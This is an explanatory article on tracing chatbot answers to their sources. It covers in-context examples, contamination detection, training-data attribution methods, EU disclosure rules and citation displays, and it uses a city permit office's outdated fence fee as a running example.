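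Performance also varied with the kind of task. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks that involved applying legal and regulatory rules, which most resemble the permit office's work, compared with 18.1% of tasks that required it to work out a pattern from data or operate in a simulated environment. With worked examples, a model often has to infer the rule, so where the office knows the rule, the office should state it as well as give examples.

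These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* still cited 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench, but that figure is for GPT-5.1. Plain examples also compare well with more elaborate ways of learning from experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over a series of related tasks, and plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowly ranked first among 12 systems.

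### When examples bring out memorised text

Examples can also improve a model's answers by helping it recall training data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and four public datasets that it had probably seen in training. They split each item in two, gave GPT-4 the first part, and counted how often it reproduced the second part exactly or almost exactly. They then repeated the test with 25 to 200 other items from the same dataset in the prompt.

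GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items without examples, depending on the dataset, and 24% to 75% with 200 examples. The improvement came from including other text from the same source in the prompt. The examples' category labels made little difference, except in one dataset where the same first half could have several endings.

On three of the four datasets, GPT-4's accuracy at the original task rose with the amount of text it could reproduce, with correlations of 0.88 or more. On the fourth, the correlation was negative. Each correlation is based on only five points, one for each number of examples, and adding examples could improve accuracy and text reproduction independently. The study gives good evidence that examples help the model reproduce memorised text, but only weak evidence that this is why they improve accuracy.

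If the permit office copies its examples from an old public list of questions and answers, the examples could lead the model to reproduce other answers from that list, including the $60 fee. If so, staff would still see the wrong answer after removing the fence example. They can check for this by replacing the copied examples with newly written ones on the same subjects.

### Using context to investigate training data

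Some researchers have used a model's response to text in the prompt as a clue to what it was trained on. In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) reason that text a model has already learned from should change its answers less than new text does. They asked four models yes/no questions from BoolQ, with and without passages from six collections. One collection was BoolQ's own passages, and the other five contained Wikipedia articles on subjects such as chemistry and law.

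They tried two ways of turning the changes into shares of credit. One compares the answers and calculates a Shapley value for each collection. The other treats the model as a mixture, in which the probability of answer *y* to question *q* is

*p*(*y* | *q*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> *π*<sub>k</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the answer of a general model, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the answer of an imaginary model specialised in collection *k*, and *π*<sub>k</sub> is that collection's share of the credit. The method assumes that adding passages from collection *k* shifts all the weight on the specialised models to *p*<sub>k</sub>. It then looks for the shares that best fit the answers. Many sets of shares fit equally well, so it also has to favour equal shares and specialised models whose answers are less certain.

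BoolQ's passages received 48% to 59% of the credit with the Shapley method and 59% to 62% with the mixture. This is weak evidence that either method can identify training data, because BoolQ's passages were written to go with its questions, and a method that only measured relevance would also rank them first. A passage about chemistry may leave an answer unchanged because the model already knows what the passage says, or because the passage has nothing to do with the question. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that their collections only stood in for real training data, and they plan to test models whose training data they control.

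Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*. They put one training example at a time in the prompt and recorded the share of test questions for which it made the correct answer more likely. They ranked the examples by this share and compared the ranking with one from a gradient-based method, which estimates the effect of training on each example. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings on an instruction-following test.

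| Type of training text | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and responses | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Questions without a document | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Questions with a document | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Prompting was a reasonable substitute only when the training text had the same form as the test. In that case, it also scored about 52,000 examples in 10 hours of processor time instead of 90, and models trained on examples chosen by either method performed about equally well. But if the assistant learned the $60 fee in training, it most likely learned it from ordinary web pages. The two rankings hardly agreed on such pages, so putting them in the prompt would be a poor way to find the one responsible.

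The permit office can still use this score to choose its examples. Staff would put each candidate example in the prompt by itself and count how many of, say, 100 practice questions it helps with. The practice questions must not come from the test.

### Detecting whether a model has seen the test

Examples in the prompt are better at revealing whether a model was trained on a whole set of questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called CoDeC. If a model has never seen a set of questions, putting one of them in the prompt shows it the style and vocabulary, which makes the next question easier to predict. If the model has memorised the set, the extra question adds no new information and can interfere with its recall.

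Suppose the permit office published 300 of its test questions last year and wants to know whether a new model has been trained on them. CoDeC takes four steps:

1. Calculate the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of one question.
2. Put another randomly chosen question from the set in front of it and calculate the average again.
3. Subtract the average in step 1 from the average in step 2.
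4. Repeat this for every question. The score is the percentage of questions for which the difference is negative.

The average might rise from −2.4 to −2.0 for an unfamiliar question and fall from −0.5 to −0.7 for a memorised one. If it falls for 45 of the 300 questions, the score is 15%, and if it falls for 270, the score is 90%. CoDeC doesn't require the model to write any answers, but like most ablation methods, it needs a service that returns the probabilities of supplied text.

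Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. It separated datasets the models had been trained on from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods. Many of the newer datasets were recent tests and news articles, and this difference in kind could have made the two groups easier to tell apart. A second experiment removes most of that doubt, because when the researchers gave four models extra training on a chosen dataset, the dataset's CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

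Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning that a dataset was in the training data. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because a very varied dataset can reach 60% without having been there. The best check is to compare several models on the same questions, including one that is older than the questions. On their project page, they report that Qwen 2.5 scored 100% on the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 27% on the test part. This matches the developer's account that it included the training part on purpose and removed questions that overlapped with the test.

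A high score does not prove that a model saw these exact questions. A model given extra training on some questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model may also recognise questions without having learned the answers. Llama 4 Scout's score of 88% on Humanity's Last Exam is a good reason to distrust its result on that test, but it doesn't show how many extra marks the model got.

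CoDeC seems to conflict with Golchin and colleagues' finding that examples help a model recall memorised text. The number of examples may explain the difference. CoDeC normally adds only one, while Golchin and colleagues used at least 25. Zawalski and colleagues found that the model's confidence in memorised text fell at first and then slowly recovered as they added more examples. Golchin and colleagues also counted exact reproductions, while CoDeC measures small changes in probability.

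If the new model scores 90% on the office's published questions and an older model scores 20%, staff should stop using those questions to compare the two. The 100 private questions would give a fairer comparison.

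## Tracing an answer to the training data

If the permit office's assistant still gives the old $60 fence fee after staff have removed every page and example from its context, the figure probably comes from the training data. Staff could ask which training texts contain the same words as the answer, which state the same fact, and which made the model more likely to give it. These may be different texts. An archived copy of the city's fence page might contain "A fence permit costs $60" word for word, and a newspaper might give the fee as "sixty dollars". But hundreds of pages from other cities where small permits cost $60 might have affected the answer more than either.

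### Matching words with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't cross the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the tool ignores any stretch that is part of a longer match.
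2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data, and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
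5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's question plus the answer.

Step 2 favours rare words as well as long stretches. If three tokens each make up one in 1,000 tokens of the training data, the product of their frequencies is one in a billion. For six tokens that each make up one in 20, the product is about 16 in a billion, so the tool ranks the shorter stretch higher.

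The tool searches an index of the training data, because reading trillions of tokens for every answer would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, like the entries in a dictionary. If part of an answer is "fence permit costs $60 this year", the tool finds where this would fall in the list, perhaps between "fence permit costs $60 for residents" and "fence permit costs $75". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, so it is "fence permit costs $60". Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list left to search. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds on average.

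Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, where 2 means the right topic and 3 a direct match. The first document shown averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the first documents, 63% scored 2 or 3, and the rest were off topic or too general. On an earlier version of the tool, GPT-4o's ratings correlated fairly well with a human expert's, at 0.73. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

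Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of an answer or as citations for it. They do suggest using the tool for fact checking, but the user has to open the matching document and judge it.

Word matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on stretches of 7 tokens, but on stretches of more than 15 its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower out of 100, because every new name broke the match.

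Matches with the training data may not cover the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. The decisions were presumably much shorter, so this doesn't show that the model copied them less often. But a short decision is hard to trace by searching for its words, as is an answer like "$60", which must appear in millions of documents.

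### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can afford to retrain a model without each of its billions of documents in turn. *Influence functions* estimate the results from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The influence of training document *z* on answer *q* is

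*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g<sub>q</sub>*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g<sub>z</sub>*.

Here *g<sub>q</sub>* and *g<sub>z</sub>* are *gradients*, lists with one number for each of the model's weights. Each number is the rate at which the loss on that text rises as the weight increases. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less importance to weights that can't change much without raising the loss on the rest of the training data. A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the expected rise in the answer's loss.

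A model with one weight, *w*, shows how this works. Suppose it learns a fee from five examples, two of $60 and three of $85, and its loss on a fee *y* is ½(*w* − *y*)². Training sets *w* to the average, $75, and *H* is 1. For the answer $85, the loss is 50 and the gradient is 75 − 85 = −10. Removing one example then has these effects:

| Example removed | Its gradient | Influence | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining |
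|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 15 | −150 | −30 | −30.5 |
| $85 | −10 | 100 | +20 | +28.1 |

Both predictions have the right sign, but the second is more than a quarter too small. The formula treats removing an example as a tiny change, but here one example is a fifth of the data.

*H* is the bigger problem with a large model. For 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. The simplest methods leave it out and compare the gradients directly. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers first, and K-FAC approximates *H* separately for each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only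 weakly to the effects of actually changing the training data.

Estimates for one model may not apply to another. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to use influence functions on language models with at least 810 million weights. It studied an assistant's answers using models smaller than the assistant's own. The patterns changed with model size, so the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant. Putting training texts in the prompt instead takes less computation, but the results agreed poorly with gradient-based estimates on ordinary text.

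If a thousand web pages list the $60 fee, any one of them may matter little, as with repeated facts in a prompt. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes a similar effect in image generators, called attribution decay, in which the more images a generator learns from, the harder it is to trace a new image to any one of them. According to Semafor, a generator might still be able to produce an image that resembles a Picasso even if all of Picasso's work were removed from its training data.

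### Texts that state a fact and texts that affect it

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this task, which they named *fact tracing*. They trained the language model mT5 further on sentences from Wikipedia summaries and selected facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. For each fact, a tracing method then had to find the sentences that stated it among about 300 others. The score was the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranked a correct sentence first would score 1.

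BM25 scored 0.78 without using the model, while the best method based on the model's gradients and internal values scored 0.68. On invented facts about things with names like "entity-3300", a gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. One likely reason for the reversal is that mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so the extra training may have added little information about the real facts. Each invented name also appeared in several forms, which made the invented facts harder to find by matching words.

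*TRAK* (2023), which introduced another gradient method, defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact. But the benchmark counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, so a method could be marked wrong for finding an example that caused the output but doesn't state the fact.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, then traced 5,415 facts across all the passages using TrackStar, BM25 and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

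| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | A passage in the top ten states the fact | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that affect the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

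Some of the passages TrackStar selected make sense as indirect evidence. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, one passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which suggests that the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as the top one for Cadillac's home city, which advertised a podcast about comics.

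The influence test measures what a passage would add to the finished model rather than what it contributed during training. A page that the model learned a fact from early on may have nothing left to add, so the true gap in influence between the passages TrackStar selected and those BM25 selected could be smaller than the test shows. Chang and colleagues also found that the passages TrackStar selected stated the fact more often as models grew larger and were trained for longer.

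They also show that results from a short list of candidates can be misleading. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.40 with about 300 candidate sentences and 0.001 with 19.6 million.

TrackStar was useful for investigating wrong answers. For 28.5% of the 1,592 facts the model got wrong, at least one of the top passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct in another sense, such as placing Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the reference answer was Australia. Staff who traced the $60 fee might likewise find that it is correct for another city with the same name.

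### What retraining showed in 2026

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and found that it had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts. For each learned fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that name was uncommon. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. It failed on 261 of the facts but still answered roughly 400 correctly.

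The filter may have missed some sentences that used unfamiliar names, and the test listed possible answers, which makes it easier to infer one. Even so, the model could probably work out many facts from related text, and there may be no single document to trace those facts to.

The researchers then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the 261 lost facts. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences under K-FAC, 19% on average mentioned both names, so at least four in five did not state the fact. Another 66% mentioned only one name. Some of these may have been real influences, since the retraining had removed many such sentences too. Of all the results, 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly because the method gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

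Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason gradient methods miss the right documents, and a way to fix it. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by TRAK fell from about 90% to under 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

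Part of the cause is the usual loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of another loss, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If the model has learned a page well enough to give "$60" a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient under the usual loss is a hundredth of its gradient under the second. The score for the page then depends mostly on words unrelated to the fee. Yu and colleagues used the second loss instead and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. Together, these changes added 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, to the share of right documents found.

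They also tested the new loss on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Removing TRAK's top-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. This is much better evidence than a ranking score because it shows that the model's accuracy depended on those documents. But the experiments used extra training on a limited set of texts, so the improvement may not carry over to a model's whole training data.

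Different methods can give very different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that best supports a claim about whose data mattered. Anyone who plans to use influence scores in a dispute over payment or blame should choose the method before seeing the results, and publish the other methods' results too.

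### DataDignity and its decoys

A method that looks for texts stating a fact has to distinguish them from texts that are merely about the same subject. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well tracing methods do this, using 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, further on the articles and several rewritten versions. They then asked the models five short questions about each article, and each tracing method had to find the article behind the model's response.

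Some of the rewritten versions were decoys, which the paper calls *anti-documents*. A decoy keeps the article's subject, name and style but removes or changes the facts that answer the questions. In the permit office example, a decoy would be a copy of the fence page without the fee. A search for pages about fence permits would rank it highly, although the model couldn't have learned the fee from it.

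The researchers trained a small ranking program on responses whose source they knew, using decoys as examples of wrong choices, and tested it on articles left out of its training. The table gives *recall at ten*, the percentage of responses with a correct source among the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The existing method in the table is whichever of eleven did best for each model and type of question.

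| Question | Best existing method | Trained ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

Li and colleagues' summary on Microsoft's website reports a rise from 35.0 to 52.2, but it compares the program with only seven existing methods, while the paper makes a stricter comparison with eleven. The gain is large in both comparisons, and the program did better in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. One existing method, which compares runs of words, found the source for only about 0.1% of the responses from one of the larger models, evidently because short answers contain too few words to match.

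The program needs to be trained on many answers whose sources are known, and nobody has such a set for a commercial model's full training data. It also searched only a few thousand articles and their variants, rather than billions of documents. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the response, but not as proof that the document caused the response.

### When the training data are secret

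OLMoTrace works for any model, but the person running it needs all of the training data, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Asking the model where it learned the $60 fee doesn't help, because its reply is generated text, not a record of its training.

Outsiders can sometimes infer that a source was in the training data. The blog nickmvincent recommends assuming that every model has learned from Wikipedia, and from other likely sources such as GitHub, unless you have a strong reason to think otherwise. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia affected a particular answer. Distinctive mistakes are better evidence. If an old city page misprinted the fee as $61.37, and the model gives that figure with no documents in its context, it very probably learned it from that page or a copy. A round figure like $60 would be much weaker evidence.

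CoDeC can test whether a model seems to have been trained on a whole set of texts. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests extending such methods to attribution. Staff could also search OLMo's public training data for the $60 sentence. A match would show that the page was in one large collection of web text, but not that another company had used it.

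The permit office can correct the answer without knowing any of this. It can't edit the provider's training data, so it has to put the $85 fee in the context and test that the assistant uses it. People who build models and people who want credit or payment for their work have the most need to trace training data.

### What the EU's summaries reveal

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what the summary must contain. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers must list:

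- the public datasets they used
- private datasets, such as those they licensed
- the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, measured by the amount of data, or the top 5% for small and medium-sized companies
- any use of data from people who use their own services.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

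If the city's domain is on a provider's list, staff learn that the provider collected a fairly large amount of text from it, but not whether that text included the fence page or whether the provider copied the page before or after the fee changed. If the domain isn't on the list, the provider may still have collected some of its pages or obtained copies through another dataset. The list also doesn't show how much any page influenced an answer. Even if a provider complied fully with these disclosure rules, a resident who got the wrong fee would have no way to find out which text it came from.

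## Showing sources so that readers can check them

A resident can't trace the $60 fee to a provider's training data but can open a page that the assistant cites. Few people open cited pages, though. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, 18% of which produced an AI summary. On visits to results pages with a summary, people clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

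The 1% is probably slightly low, because Pew recorded at most three links per summary and some summaries had more. The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't measure the effect of the summaries, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten or more words. Many short searches are probably the name of a website, and people who type one usually want to open that site.

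Surveys suggest more checking than citation clicks do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, since the 95% would include someone who checks one answer a month. The most common method was to look for more information online, which citation clicks don't measure.

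Even people with a reason to check sources mostly don't open the links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover rate, about 22%, and the highest click rate, about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the rates were low for all nine.

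### Trust in answers with irrelevant citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and others got citations to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and hovering over a citation to see its address counted as a check.

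The paper also reports that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers with random citations that people had checked, and 7.73 for answers with no citations. People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The test comparing zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.3, the test statistic would fall from 10.2 to about 2.8, which is not significant at the 5% level.

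*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two unnamed models' answers to their own questions. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29.

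As Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the citations caused people to vote for the answers. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more claims and more citations of both kinds. The irrelevant pages were often on a related subject, which may be why voters didn't penalize them as Ding and colleagues' participants penalized random ones. Related pages are more worrying for the permit office, because a resident is less likely to notice a link to the wrong page about fences than a link to a page about volcanoes.

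In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong. One wrong answer, for example, advised watering a snake plant every day. The screenshots had source icons, a sign of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. Ratings differed by the same amount between answers with a high-confidence sign (3.77) and those with a low-confidence sign (3.62), although the researchers had put both signs on right and wrong answers. The differences in rated accuracy between the kinds of indicator were small enough that they could be due to chance. Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing icons, not whether sources help people check answers.

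An operator who asks residents only whether they trust the assistant will therefore learn little. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates trust, which is a belief, from reliance, which it measures as how often people accept answers as correct. It also measures how accurately people judge answers and how long they take. The permit office could show volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers in the old and new displays. If acceptance of wrong answers falls from 80% with the old display to 50% with the new one, and acceptance of right answers stays at 95%, the new display is better, even if people say they trust it less.

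### Choosing what to display

A single list of links under the answer is the easiest display to build, but it doesn't show which source belongs to which claim, or which claims have no source. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed generally wanted sources tied to specific claims. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) provides some behavioural evidence from 372 people who wrote short essays with an AI research assistant. Each person used one of four displays: a list hidden behind a button, a card that appears when the reader hovers over a citation, cards at the foot of each answer, or cards beside the text.

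People who saw cards at the foot of the text cited fewer sources after the fourth exchange, perhaps because the earlier cards had scrolled out of sight. But about 60% of participants had stopped by then, so this result reflects only those who chose to continue. Cards beside the text helped most when there were many sources. Estimates by He and Liu imply that essays written with these cards scored higher than those written with the hidden list once the conversation contained more than about 18 citations. The researchers found no effect of the displays on trust.

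People opened an average of 4.5 sources with the hidden list and 1.2 with the hover cards. The hover cards already showed the title, website and a short extract, which gave people less reason to open the page, so the difference in clicks doesn't mean that the hidden list led to better checking. An operator that measures success by clicks would wrongly reject a display that makes checking easier but reduces clicks.

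That is also a reason to quote the supporting passage next to the claim. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred quotations because they saved work and showed exactly what the answer had taken from the source. This fits Ouyang and Narechania's study, in which students hovered more than they clicked. The main danger is that a quotation leaves out a condition. If the next sentence on the page is "Corner lots need a permit at any height," the display should include it.

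The evidence on marking doubtful claims is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which answers were easier to validate when their parts were highlighted by how factual they were. In another, highlighting uncertain parts made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Rejecting right answers is hard to avoid if the support checker makes mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 claims have support, and the checker wrongly flags 20% of those and correctly flags 90% of the other ten. It marks 18 supported claims and nine unsupported ones, so two thirds of the markers are wrong, and residents will learn to ignore them. The office should start by marking claims that have no citation, which are easier because a program can detect them without judging any text.

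None of these studies tested whether showing a source's date helps. It probably does for facts that change, since readers can't otherwise tell an old fee from a new one, and chatbots differ in how current their sources are. Ouyang and Narechania rated the timeliness of references from 1 to 4, and the averages in July 2025 ranged from 1.76 for Hunyuan-TurboS to 3.39 for ChatGPT. The date a fact took effect ("fee valid from 1 July") is more useful than the date the page was last updated ("page updated 3 December"), because a page that got a new logo last week can still list last year's fee.

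The studies also didn't test labels that separate support from contribution, but the interviews suggest a need for them. One person took a link to mean that the chatbot had done research to write its answer. Another thought "high confidence" meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer. People also interpreted percentages differently, as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or the share that came from the source.

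The wording should describe the test that the office performed. Most residents need only a statement that the page supports the answer, such as "This page contains the rule." The office should display a statement that the page contributed to the answer, such as "The answer changed when we removed this page," only after running that test, and it can keep such statements in the staff's records instead.

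### One answer with three claims

Suppose a resident asks about a seven-foot fence, and the assistant's draft answer is: "Your fence needs a permit. The permit costs $60. You should get it within ten working days." The zoning guide supports the first sentence, an outdated page supports the second, and the third has no source. The display might look like this:

| Claim | Always visible | Visible after a tap |
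|---|---|---|
| Your fence needs a permit. | Zoning guide, valid from 12 March | "Fences over six feet need a permit," with the sentences around it and a link |
| The permit costs $60. | This fee may be out of date. Call the permit desk before you pay. | "Fence permit: $60," with a link and a note that the page has not changed since February, but the city issued new fees on 1 July |
| You should get it within ten working days. | No source found | The permit desk's phone number |

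The warnings are always visible because few residents will tap anything. The supporting passage can stay folded away, which keeps the answer short.

The software can produce the fee warning by comparing the date of the page's last change with the date of the latest fee order. It should then search the order and, if it finds $85 there, correct the answer. The warning is only for cases where a page is old but the search finds nothing newer. The office may prefer to delete the sentence about waiting times, since a resident can manage without it. For safety questions, such as digging near a gas pipe, the assistant should never give an instruction that has no source.

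### From a reader's correction to a reference question

Each claim should also have a "Report a mistake" button. If a resident reports that the desk charged $85, the software saves the question, the whole answer, the claim, the cited passage and the versions of the model and prompt. An employee then checks the fee order, because the resident could be mistaken or could have paid for a different permit.

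If the resident is right, staff correct the page and check whether the reference set has a question about the fence fee. If it does, they need to find out why the weekly test missed the error. The reference answer may also have been out of date, or the resident's wording may have led the search to a different page. If the set has no such question, staff write one in the resident's words and check it like any other reference question before adding it to the next version.

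Staff should report the score on questions taken from complaints separately from the main score. The assistant failed each of these questions at least once, so adding 20 of them to the main set would lower its score even though the assistant hadn't changed. Some of those failures also happened by chance, so the score on these questions will tend to rise at the next test even if nobody fixes anything.

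### What readers, authors and operators want

The display above is designed for readers who want to verify a claim, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* argues that no single attribution method can suit everyone. In its fact-checking example, authors want the service to show quotations, so that it can't misrepresent them, and to share its revenue. Users want a simple answer for free. The company wants to earn as much as possible, so it prefers whatever users like. Under the framework, the parties first identify who is affected and negotiate what attribution should achieve. They then choose what to attribute, which method to use, and how to order the sources.

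Crediting authors and helping readers check a claim can require different source orders. The framework suggests ranking the oldest of several similar sources first, so that people can't collect the credit by copying a text. This is fair to authors, but readers need the source that shows the fact is still true. For example, a 2009 newsletter that was the first to explain the six-foot limit would rank above the current zoning guide. An operator can serve both authors and readers by citing the current rule next to the claim and crediting the earlier author on a separate line.

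Creative Commons, which publishes widely used licences for sharing work, recommends in *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026) giving each source's title, author, address and licence. It also warns that a credited author can still lose the traffic that paid for the work. Pew's figures imply that if 10,000 people see a summary that cites three pages, about 100 will click a link in it, or roughly 33 for each page.

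One response is to pay publishers. The framework describes a deal between ProRata, which runs an AI answer service, and an organisation representing 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata advertises that it shares half its revenue with its partners, and the publishers control which articles it can use. But Creative Commons notes that ProRata hasn't published its method for attributing answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the money goes to the sources the answers relied on.

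Private sources create a further problem for operators. If the permit assistant can read a neighbour's application, its answer could reveal the phone number in it, even if the link is hidden. A file's title can also reveal too much. The software should therefore check which documents the resident may see before retrieval, and give the model only those. Residents can't check a claim against an internal staff manual they can't open, so staff should publish the relevant rule on a public page and cite that page.

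### The duty on Google in the UK

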